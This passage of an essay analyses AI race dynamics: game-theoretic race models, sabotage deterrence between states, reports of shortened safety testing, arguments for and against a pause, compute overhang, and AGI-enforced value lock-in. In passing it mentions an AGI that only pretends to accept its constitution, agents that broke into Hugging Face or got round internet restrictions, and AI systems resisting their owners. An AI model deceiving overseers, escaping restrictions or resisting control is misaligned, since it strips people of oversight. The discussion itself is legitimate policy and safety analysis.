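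A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, its rival can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. Winning this way is worth about 0.4 to the rival, and letting the leader win is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the rival cuts. If the leader chooses 0.6, the rival would have to go below 0.3 to win, and letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the rival no longer gains by cutting. The leader therefore settles on 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

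The winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 would give a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with random capabilities and μ set to 1. At that value, abandoning every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
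|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Greater hostility between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, though only a few organisations can now afford to train the best models.

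Supporters of speed can accept this model and reply that a large lead gives a developer time to be careful. Suppose full precautions would take 12 months and enmity is 1. A three-month lead then leaves time for a quarter of the precautions, and a 12-month lead leaves time for all of them. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives this reply some support with a model of rival states. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

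But only the leader makes the race safer by speeding up. A follower that speeds up narrows the gap and leaves the leader less room to take precautions. Leads also tend to shrink as more competitors join. In the model, the average gap between the top two teams is a third of the range of capability when there are two teams, and a sixth when there are five. On Epoch AI's scores from spring 2026, the next three American companies were two to four months behind the leader.

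### Seeing a rival stop

The finding that information is dangerous needs qualifying. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out in *Information in risky technology races* that public knowledge of capabilities can keep a team from starting a dangerous race because it wrongly believes it is behind. The effect also depends on what the information is about. A developer may cut corners if it knows a rival is close, but may be able to stop if it knows the rival has stopped.

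Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study the second kind of information. In their model, two firms develop a technology, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm continues as long as the percentage gain in its profits from further development exceeds the risk of disaster. If another month of work would raise profits by 3% with the rival standing still, the firm would accept a 2% risk of disaster that month but not a 4% risk. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the risk outweighs the gain, because the one that stops can count on the other to follow.

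If news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each firm has too little trust that its rival is rational enough to stop, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. Fudenberg and Koh quote Hassabis and Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors joined it. If they meant it, the obstacle to a pause at their companies may already be coordination. But a longtermist would want to stop much earlier than these firms, which count only their own lost profits.

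Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the pace could affect the danger. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab gains from finishing early but considers only its own share of the danger its speed adds.

| Who sets the pace | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
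|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs under a common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the figures of 18 months and 75% from the AI Futures Project and uses them as inputs. The model therefore shows how much a common rule could help if full-speed development is very dangerous and safety research keeps making progress, but it doesn't show that racing is this dangerous. Racing also offsets some of the benefit of better safety work. If every lab had to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would race faster, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%.

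### Rival states and sabotage

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reason for a state to race is also a reason not to. States would race because they expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. If a rival expects the same, it has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The rival might keep up by spying, which would erase the first state's lead. If security is good enough to keep spies out, the rival may see force as its only option. An AI powerful enough to provide a decisive military advantage would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it.

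The risk of war is a problem for the reply that a large lead gives the leader time for safety. A rival has the strongest reason to attack when it expects to lose, and may hold off if it thinks it can still win. So the race is least likely to end in war when it is close, which is also when the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. Holding back is then better if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in nine. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing would be better whatever the rival did.

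They grant that a state might still race if it cared only about its own survival. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If Americans consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it. A longtermist would value the two outcomes separately. If China also had a 10% chance of losing control, holding back would mean a 2% chance of lost control and an 18% chance of a Chinese-led future. Building would then be better only if the Chinese-led future were worth less than about 56% of an American-led one.

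In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with payoffs that favour racing and then revise them. They lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not bring dominance. Each side gets 3 if both hold back, and a side that holds back alone gets 0.

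They warn that only the order of these numbers matters. The revised payoffs don't justify restraint if the rival's choice is independent of one's own, because racing is at least as good whatever the rival does. The argument for restraint therefore also depends on their claim that restraint makes the rival more likely to hold back. If restraint raises that chance from 20% to 60%, the average payoff is 1.8 for holding back and 1.4 for racing. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

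Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states deter one another from racing by threatening sabotage. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, any project aimed at superintelligence could face covert sabotage, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutually assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. They think sabotage would cost a threatened state much less than trying to win the race. If they are right, a country can't count on keeping a lead long enough to use it for safety.

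The threat of attack could slow AI without a treaty, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would work for long. Better methods would eventually let developers build advanced systems without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. If strong computer security blocked cyberattacks, missiles could be the only effective threat left, and a government might fire them after wrongly concluding that a rival was training a dangerous model. States might also train their AI systems to outmanoeuvre rivals, which could encourage the systems to seek power. But racing could lead to nuclear war too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say which course is more likely to cause one.

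A war over data centres could make the AI transition more dangerous even if the war were limited and humanity recovered, because the survivors would probably trust one another less and hide their next AI projects better.

### Evidence that competition cuts safety work

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test new models for safety. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report cited eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says testers got six months with GPT-4 but only days with the newer o3. The sources said testing had become less thorough and blamed OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

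This is direct evidence about a leading developer, but it compares only two models and relies on anonymous sources. Better tools or experience with earlier models could explain part of the reduction, but not the complaints about too few resources. OpenAI and Anthropic also halted valuable work for safety reasons in 2026, so competition does not always override safety concerns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. It finds only limited evidence on whether companies' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

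Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants race in pairs by choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. That risk could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

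The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players took unsafe options about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option nearly doubled if the opponent had just done so. Players also seemed more careful when ahead, which fits the reply about large leads, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Winners tended to make more unsafe choices than losers.

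The experiment shows how a race could spread unsafe behaviour from one developer to another. It can't show how much competition matters, because every participant was competing. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. People might be more careful if their choices endangered others, or less careful if others suffered most of the harm.

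### Belrose's case against a pause

Stopping could be dangerous even if racing is too. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would hold back AI safety research. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, she wrote, alignment researchers had nothing remotely like a general intelligence to study. They relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments, and she thinks much of this work misled people.

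In Belrose's view, alignment research made real progress once researchers had large language models. They learned to train models on human ratings of their answers, and developed Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers according to written principles. Belrose expected a pause to bring back an alignment "winter", in which false ideas would survive because nobody could test them. She also warned that work would move to countries that had not joined the pause, and that AI might advance suddenly once the pause ended.

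Belrose puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from technical alignment failures at 1–2%. On that estimate, even a perfect pause could reduce the risk by at most two percentage points. She thinks an effective worldwide ban would carry a 30–40% chance of tyranny, so she opposes one even if it is feasible. Someone who puts the alignment risk at 20% has at least ten times as much to gain from better safety research. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous AI is.

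One critic replied that the new training methods may only teach a model to play a nicer character, without changing its goals. If so, the failure of earlier theories doesn't show that the current methods will succeed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that alignment researchers benefit from having advanced models to study and to use as assistants. But they point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation before the next replaces it. Testing also does little good if developers can't stop when a test reveals danger.

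Safety researchers need both new models and time to study them. If a new generation comes out every year instead of every six months, they have twice as long to study each one and still get new models, so Belrose's argument is stronger against a complete stop than against a slowdown.

The advances of 2025 and 2026 support her judgement about 2023. A pause then would have left researchers with GPT-4 or weaker models, so they could not have studied agents like those that broke into Hugging Face or got round restrictions on internet access. But such incidents cast doubt on her optimism about alignment, since both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose methods she had praised, reported serious ones.

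Belrose's argument is weaker against a pause now, because researchers already have systems that misbehave in important ways and can help with the research. OpenAI could keep studying GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved, without building a stronger one. She could reply that superintelligence may fail in ways that no current system does. That seriously limits what a pause can achieve, but racing ahead doesn't solve the problem, since people would discover those failures only after building the dangerous system.

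If a pause stopped safety research, Belrose would be right that it backfires, because the AI systems already in use would keep adding risk, as they do in Gan's model.

### How large an overhang could be

An overhang is computing power or better methods that pile up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when the pause ends. Suppose the supply of chips normally doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and every eight months better methods halve the computing power a system needs, the estimate Carlsmith cites. After a year, both improvements together could let developers train a model with about 11 times as much effective computing power.

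The table shows how much of this would build up during a 12-month pause and how much delay would remain if developers used it all on the first day after the pause.

| Progress during the pause | Increase in effective computing power | Ordinary progress this is worth | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods improve as usual | 11 times | 12 months | none |
| Chips improve as usual, methods don't improve | 4 times | 7 months | 5 months |
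| Both improve at half speed | 3.4 times | 6 months | 6 months |
| Neither improves | none | none | 12 months |

Even in the first row, the jump only returns AI to where it would have been without a pause. Researchers get an extra year to study the old models but lose the chance to study the ones in between. If studying them would have revealed problems while they were still manageable, the pause could leave the world worse off.

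AI could briefly get ahead of the old trend if developers also moved chips from serving customers to training. Doubling the share of chips used for training would put them about three and a half months ahead. That is a real danger if the pause ends in a race, but it would cost the companies much of their income from customers.

There are several reasons to expect a smaller jump after a pause. A pause would probably slow the search for better methods, as Carlsmith expects. Companies may order fewer chips if they can't use them to train larger models, although customer demand would sustain some growth. Large training runs also take months, so developers could not use all the accumulated chips and methods at once.

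A slowdown also leaves an overhang. In Gan's model, halving the share of computing power used for capability research lengthens the 18-month period to only about 22 months, partly because the slower lab has more chips when it reaches each later stage.

How a pause ends may matter more than how much computing power builds up during it. A supporter of a moratorium told Belrose that nobody was proposing to stop for a while and then remove all limits. Regulators could raise the limit on training runs gradually. After a one-year pause, if they let effective computing power grow 11-fold a year, its usual rate, developers would stay a year behind the old trend. If they allowed twice as many doublings a year, developers would catch up after a year but would still pass through every intermediate level of computing power.

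A pause can be lifted gradually only if someone remains in charge of lifting it. If a government broke the agreement and its rivals rushed to respond, they could all use their stockpiled chips at once. Limiting the production of advanced chips, as well as their use, would keep those stockpiles smaller.

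## Whether the first mover's values would last

A government that races accepts the dangers of haste because it wants to win, but a longtermist will want it to win only if the results last. In the earlier table on a democratic lead, the confident advocate gave a 90% chance that a lead becomes dominance and a 90% chance that the winner's values then shape the long run. The doubtful advocate put both at 50%. That difference alone makes delay look more than three times as harmful to the confident advocate as to the doubtful one.

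History seems to support an advocate who doubts that the first mover's values would last, since empires fall and each generation drops some of its parents' beliefs. Forethought replies that past change need not continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

### How AI could preserve values

Past rulers could not control the distant future because they died, could not choose the next generation's values, and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman wrote in 2022, argues that AGI could remove these limits. The argument has three conditions:

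1. An institution can store a detailed set of goals and copy it without error.
2. AI systems can pursue those goals faithfully and enforce the institution's rules.
3. The institution has "uncontested military and economic dominance", so nobody outside can overthrow it.

Forethought describes how a dominant power might make its values last. The power would train an AGI to understand a constitution and want to enforce it, then build the same loyalty into every military and police robot. It would keep copies of the original AGI in several places. As the working systems learned and changed, it could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. If the meaning of the constitution were disputed, the regime could ask its founders what they had intended.

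Keeping the copies safe would be easy. If a regime has ten copies, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and replaces lost ones annually, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 10⁻²⁰, or about one in 100 billion over a billion years. The calculation assumes independent losses, so it fails if an enemy attacks every site at once or all the copies share a flaw.

The second condition is harder to meet because it requires solving the alignment problem. An AGI that only pretended to accept the constitution would preserve its own goals instead, and a country that won by neglecting safety would be more likely to build such an AGI. Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that such lasting institutions are technically feasible. They assume the third condition is met and largely don't discuss the politics needed to meet it.

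Values could also persist without a constitution. Forethought imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. A later dictator might not need surveillance, because he could have his subjects designed to support him sincerely. Free societies could make a similar mistake by designing their successors to agree with them. Max Planck thought science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, designing successors who agree would end it.

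A regime can make its control permanent in stages. If its leaders can secure power for ten years, they can use those years to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how the chance of failure changes from one step to the next. If each step has a 10% chance of failing, the regime has only about a 17% chance of completing the 17 steps needed to last a million years. If the first step has a 10% chance of failing and that chance halves with each later step, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

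### From a lead to dominance

Being first matters for the third condition because an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI, could turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought expects such an explosion to leave one country, or one group of allies, far more powerful than all others.

One route is for a country to outgrow the rest of the world. Let g be its yearly growth rate and r the growth rate of everyone else. The ratio of its output to theirs rises by a factor of (1 + g) ÷ (1 + r) each year, so the time needed to raise that ratio F times is

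t = ln F ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ (1 + r)).

A country with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share at market exchange rates, produces a third as much as everyone else combined. To reach half of world output, it must triple that ratio. To reach 90%, it must produce nine times as much as everyone else, which is 27 times the starting ratio, so F is 27.

| Its yearly growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to reach half of world output | Years to reach 90% |
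|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 57 | 171 |
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 |
| 30% | 3% | 4.7 | 14 |
| 100% | 3% | 1.7 | 5 |
| 100% | 50% | 3.8 | 11 |

To reach 90% at ordinary growth rates, a country would have to stay ahead for longer than most states have kept the same constitution. If AI doubled its economy every year, it could get there in about four years. If AI also let the followers grow by 50% a year, as in the last row, the leader would need more than twice as long, which would give them more time to copy its methods or form an alliance against it.

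A country that merely starts earlier gains much less. If two equal economies both grow by 30% a year and one starts six months ahead, it stays about 14% larger. Forethought's expectation therefore depends on growth that keeps accelerating. In a simple model of this, output is inversely proportional to the time left until a date when growth would become infinite. If the follower's date is six months after the leader's, the leader is 5% ahead ten years before its own date, 50% ahead with a year to go, and seven times as large with a month to go.

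No real economy would grow to infinite size, because growth would slow as energy, materials or new ideas ran short. The follower might then reach the same level six months after the leader. Accelerating growth therefore gives the leader a brief opportunity, and the leader would gain permanent dominance only if it used that time to stop its rivals. It might choose not to, just as the United States did not use its nuclear weapons to take over the world when it was the only country that had them, from 1945 to 1949.

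The leader could also secure a lasting advantage in space without conquering anyone. Forethought estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. But easy defence would also protect the follower at home, so power might be permanently divided, with the leader holding the larger share.

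### A narrow target

Even permanent dominance would matter little if almost any winner would create an excellent future, but MacAskill (2025) argues that such futures are hard to reach in *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse. The series defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "mostly-great" future as one at least half as good.

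If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future would be worth 10% of the best feasible one, which is close to MacAskill's own view, then removing every risk to survival would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%). Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as making survival certain. MacAskill acknowledges that improving the future may be harder than preventing a catastrophe, and he does not claim that it should come first.

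A good future could miss most of its potential because its value may be the product of several factors. If there are five factors and each is at 60% of its best level, the result is about 8% of the maximum. People who agree today may also want very different things once technology can provide them. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences both want better health. But given enough power, the first might fill the galaxy with minds in constant, featureless bliss, which the second could consider nearly worthless.

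Some readers of early drafts thought that even a dictator would probably work out what is truly valuable and then pursue it. Forethought doubts this, because a ruler could still choose superintelligent advisers who share his assumptions, as politicians do with their advisers now, or hear a sound moral argument and not care.

Forethought also considers how far people's values would converge after long reflection in good conditions. Almost nobody might agree, humans might agree with one another but not with AI systems or aliens, or many kinds of mind might reach the same view. Forethought thinks agreement only among humans is less likely than people tend to assume, because shared human preferences are too vague to pick out the very best future.

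The argument that one country must win the AI race because its people have better values is weaker if reflection would lead either almost everyone or almost no one to the same values. If almost no one would converge, an American should expect most other Americans to want a future she would consider a waste. If nearly everyone would converge, Chinese citizens who were free to reflect would reach the same view as Americans. National values matter most if people would converge with their compatriots but not with foreigners, which is even narrower than agreement among humans in general. A stronger reason to prefer a liberal winner is that it might leave people free to reflect and several groups with enough power to bargain.

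### Trade between value systems

Forethought considers bargaining the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if such futures are a narrow target. Suppose most people want prosperous human societies near home, while a small group wants as many happy lives as possible anywhere. If the majority got the Milky Way and the minority got all the other reachable galaxies, each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Superintelligent negotiators could find many more such deals, and AI systems could enforce the contracts.

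This wouldn't work as well among groups that all want as many resources as possible and don't care where or when they get them, because each galaxy one group gained would be lost to another. Forethought guesses that if one person in a thousand cares altruistically about such vast quantities, altruists would make up about 1% of the people who want unlimited resources. The rest might want shrines to themselves, or more galaxies than their neighbours. If no trade were possible, the altruists would get about 1% of the resources controlled by everyone who wants unlimited resources.

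Threats could do more damage. A group that did not care about animals could threaten to mistreat billions of them unless people who did care handed over resources. Carrying out even a small fraction of such threats might cause enough suffering to outweigh much of the good elsewhere, especially on views that give suffering more weight than happiness.

Bargaining also requires several value systems to have some power. Forethought considers cases in which as few as one person in a million holds the right values and can bargain for them. If a handful of people control everything, probably none of them holds those values. Majority rule has a milder form of the same problem, since voters could ban something that matters little to them but a great deal to a minority. So a first mover who shared power with people she disagreed with might leave a better future than one who imposed good but imperfect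 values on everyone.

### Markets, elections and first owners

Goldstein and Salib think that longtermists exaggerate the danger of lock-in because they pay too little attention to institutions. In the industrial age, John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie built enormous early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today. Owners sold assets to people who could use them better, competitors developed substitutes, and the American government broke up Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib expect early leads in space to erode in similar ways, even if the first to arrive could claim whatever they found.

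They argue that elections correct mistakes similarly. Voters can remove a government when they notice that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. This protection becomes more valuable as the future becomes less predictable and dictators can live longer.

Goldstein and Salib observe that no institution in history has had the dominance that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. Separation of powers, regular elections and individual rights exist to prevent such dominance. They also see no reason why the members of a free society would agree to a permanent arrangement when they already have contracts and laws, which they can make as strong or as temporary as they like.

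That is a good reply to the idea that countries might negotiate their way into lock-in. It is weaker against a country that achieves lock-in through growth, because such a country wouldn't need anyone's consent. The growth table also suggests why no country has done this yet. A country that grows two percentage points faster than the rest needs 171 years to reach 90% of world output, which gives its rivals several generations to respond. No large economy has ever doubled every year while the others barely grew.

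The Standard Oil analogy has a similar weakness. Standard Oil's competitors could find new oilfields, its founder grew old, and the government was strong enough to break it up in 1911. A state that dominated the world would have no government above it, and its rulers might not age. Once scientists had discovered nearly everything, nobody would invent a substitute for what it controlled. The analogy therefore applies better to an AI company in a working democracy than to a state that already dominates the world.

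Trade would not necessarily take wealth away from the first owners either. Goldstein and Salib discuss a "Coasean singularity", named after the economist Ronald Coase, in which AI makes bargaining so easy that people negotiate away every inefficiency. The main question left is who starts with what. A first owner of a million galaxies might sell most of them to people who could use them better, but he would expect something equally valuable in return. His heirs could therefore still be rich enough to decide what much of the universe is used for.

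Goldstein and Salib also rely on the example of Marx, who did not foresee the welfare state. But the model of democracy they borrow from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explains such redistribution partly by the fear of revolution. The rich could promise to share their wealth while the poor threatened to revolt, but everyone knew they might break the promise once the threat had passed. Giving poor people the vote made the promise credible. If AI soldiers removed the threat of revolution, the rich would no longer need to promise to share their wealth.

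Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, and that AI systems with their own goals might demand a share of the wealth. Either could make lock-in harder, but this offers longtermists little reassurance, since cheap weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that resist their owners are among the main dangers that safety research is meant to prevent.

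Goldstein and Salib have a better answer for countries that are still democratic when AGI arrives. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, warns that governments funded by taxes on AI would lose interest in citizens whose labour they no longer needed, as some oil states have. Goldstein and Salib point out that those states own the oil and need few people to extract it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still need its owners to cooperate, and a majority of voters could force a single dominant company to share its profits. Norway's government has vast oil wealth and still answers to voters. This argument gives reason to hope that a democracy with working elections could keep them, but less hope of recovery after a coup, when the people in control of the AI systems would no longer have to win elections.

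The two sides also mean different things by "error". Voters notice hunger, war and unemployment, but they would probably not notice if a rich and contented civilisation had achieved only a tenth of its possible value, which is the kind of failure MacAskill worries about most. Goldstein and Salib accept that liberalism might achieve only a tenth of the possible value, and say it would still be the best choice if nothing else did better. In one of their examples, a well-meaning group seizes power and has a 20% chance of producing a future worth half the maximum, for an expected value of 10% of the maximum, while liberal institutions are certain to deliver 45%.

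Goldstein and Salib also doubt that value lock-in would matter much. They argue that markets serve people's preferences even when people are selfish, so a society with fixed values could still give its members what they want. But they acknowledge that their argument assumes welfare consists in getting what you want. If pleasure, friendship or knowledge matters in itself, fixed values could direct an efficient market towards the wrong things for a very long time.

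### How lock-in affects the choice between speed and delay

If the first mover's values will last, it matters more that a bad government does not develop advanced AI first, and that a good one does not lock in values it has never properly examined. Because the first concern favors speed and the second favors delay, they may largely cancel.

Suppose the delay in the earlier example could either raise the future from 8% of its possible value to 16% or hand power to people who would lower it to 4%. Delay has the higher expected value if the chance of improvement is above one in three. Now suppose anybody's values have only a one-in-ten chance of lasting, and that the delay otherwise makes no difference. The expected gain and loss both shrink to a tenth, but the threshold for the chance of improvement if values do last is still one in three. Evidence that lock-in is likely is therefore not by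 itself a reason to prefer speed.

The threshold depends much more on how harmful a bad winner would be. Forethought warns that people who fight their way to world domination are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. If the worse outcome is −8% instead of 4%, delay needs a two-in-three chance of improving matters. Longtermists who fear that kind of ruler have equally strong reasons to oppose a delay or a race that makes one more likely.

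Lock-in also makes it harder to compare a victory over foreign rivals with a victory over misaligned AI. Many longtermists confidently expect an AI-run civilisation to be worse than a human-run one, but doubt that anyone can predict whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better distant future. Forethought finds this inconsistent, since both are judgements about the quality of a future civilisation. People can still hold that the gap between human and AI rule is much larger than the gap between American and Chinese dominance, but they can't dismiss the question of which country wins merely because the distant future is hard to predict.

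MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be "a great mistake", so he doesn't conclude that the side with the right values should hurry. His proposals for keeping options open include slowing the intelligence explosion and making commitments explicitly temporary. Temporary commitments would need strong protection, because the people in charge could reach lock-in escape velocity before their commitments expired. An emergency government that wins a race and an agency that enforces a pause both pose this danger.

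Goldstein and Salib object to reflecting for very long before making irreversible choices. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes roughly 360 times larger in two centuries, so a society that wanted to think before everything changed would have to hold back even ordinary growth. They suspect this would require illiberal policies, and argue that free societies already reflect as they go along. A ban on superintelligence alone, like the one Ord favours, would restrict much less, but two centuries of other inventions would still transform the society doing the reflecting.

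Some agreements about the long-term future may be easier to reach before AGI arrives. Forethought points out that most people today would be satisfied with modest shares of the future's wealth, because having more of it soon stops improving their lives. They might readily agree to leave distant galaxies to those who care about them. Once people are billions of times richer and have satisfied their ordinary wants, they may start to want galaxies too. A delay would give governments more time to negotiate before then.
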